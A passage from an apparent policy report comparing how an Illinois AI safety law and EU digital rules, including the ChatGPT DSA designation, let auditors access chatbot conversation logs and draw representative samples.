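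The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see "all materials reasonably necessary" to check whether the developer follows the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The audit clause doesn't mention usage logs. If a developer's published safety plan relies on monitoring all conversations for attempts to build weapons, an auditor could reasonably argue that checking this requires the complete log. That argument would be much harder to make for chats that encourage delusions or emotional dependency.

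The law also lets developers forbid copying and require auditors to work on site. Those rules would suit a check that releases only totals, but they would make the work hard for anyone else to repeat. The public will see only a redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

EU law gives auditors the strongest rights of the three. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires a company to give its auditor access to all data necessary for the audit, including personal data. Samples must be representative of the audited period. The auditor must choose the sampling method and sample size "without interference by the audited provider" and justify both in the report. These rules would support most of the eight steps, but the auditor still couldn't see chats that the company has already erased.

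They now apply to ChatGPT, at least in part. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had placed an AI chatbot under the act's strictest rules, and gave OpenAI four months to comply. The first audit period should therefore begin around the start of January 2027, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that date.

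Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers will also be able to request data to study risks to society. Other researchers have a right only to public data, which won't help them much with private chats.

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but many chats involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. They also see a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, an auditor could draw a perfectly random sample of ChatGPT searches and still have no chance of selecting a conversation about suicide that never used the web.
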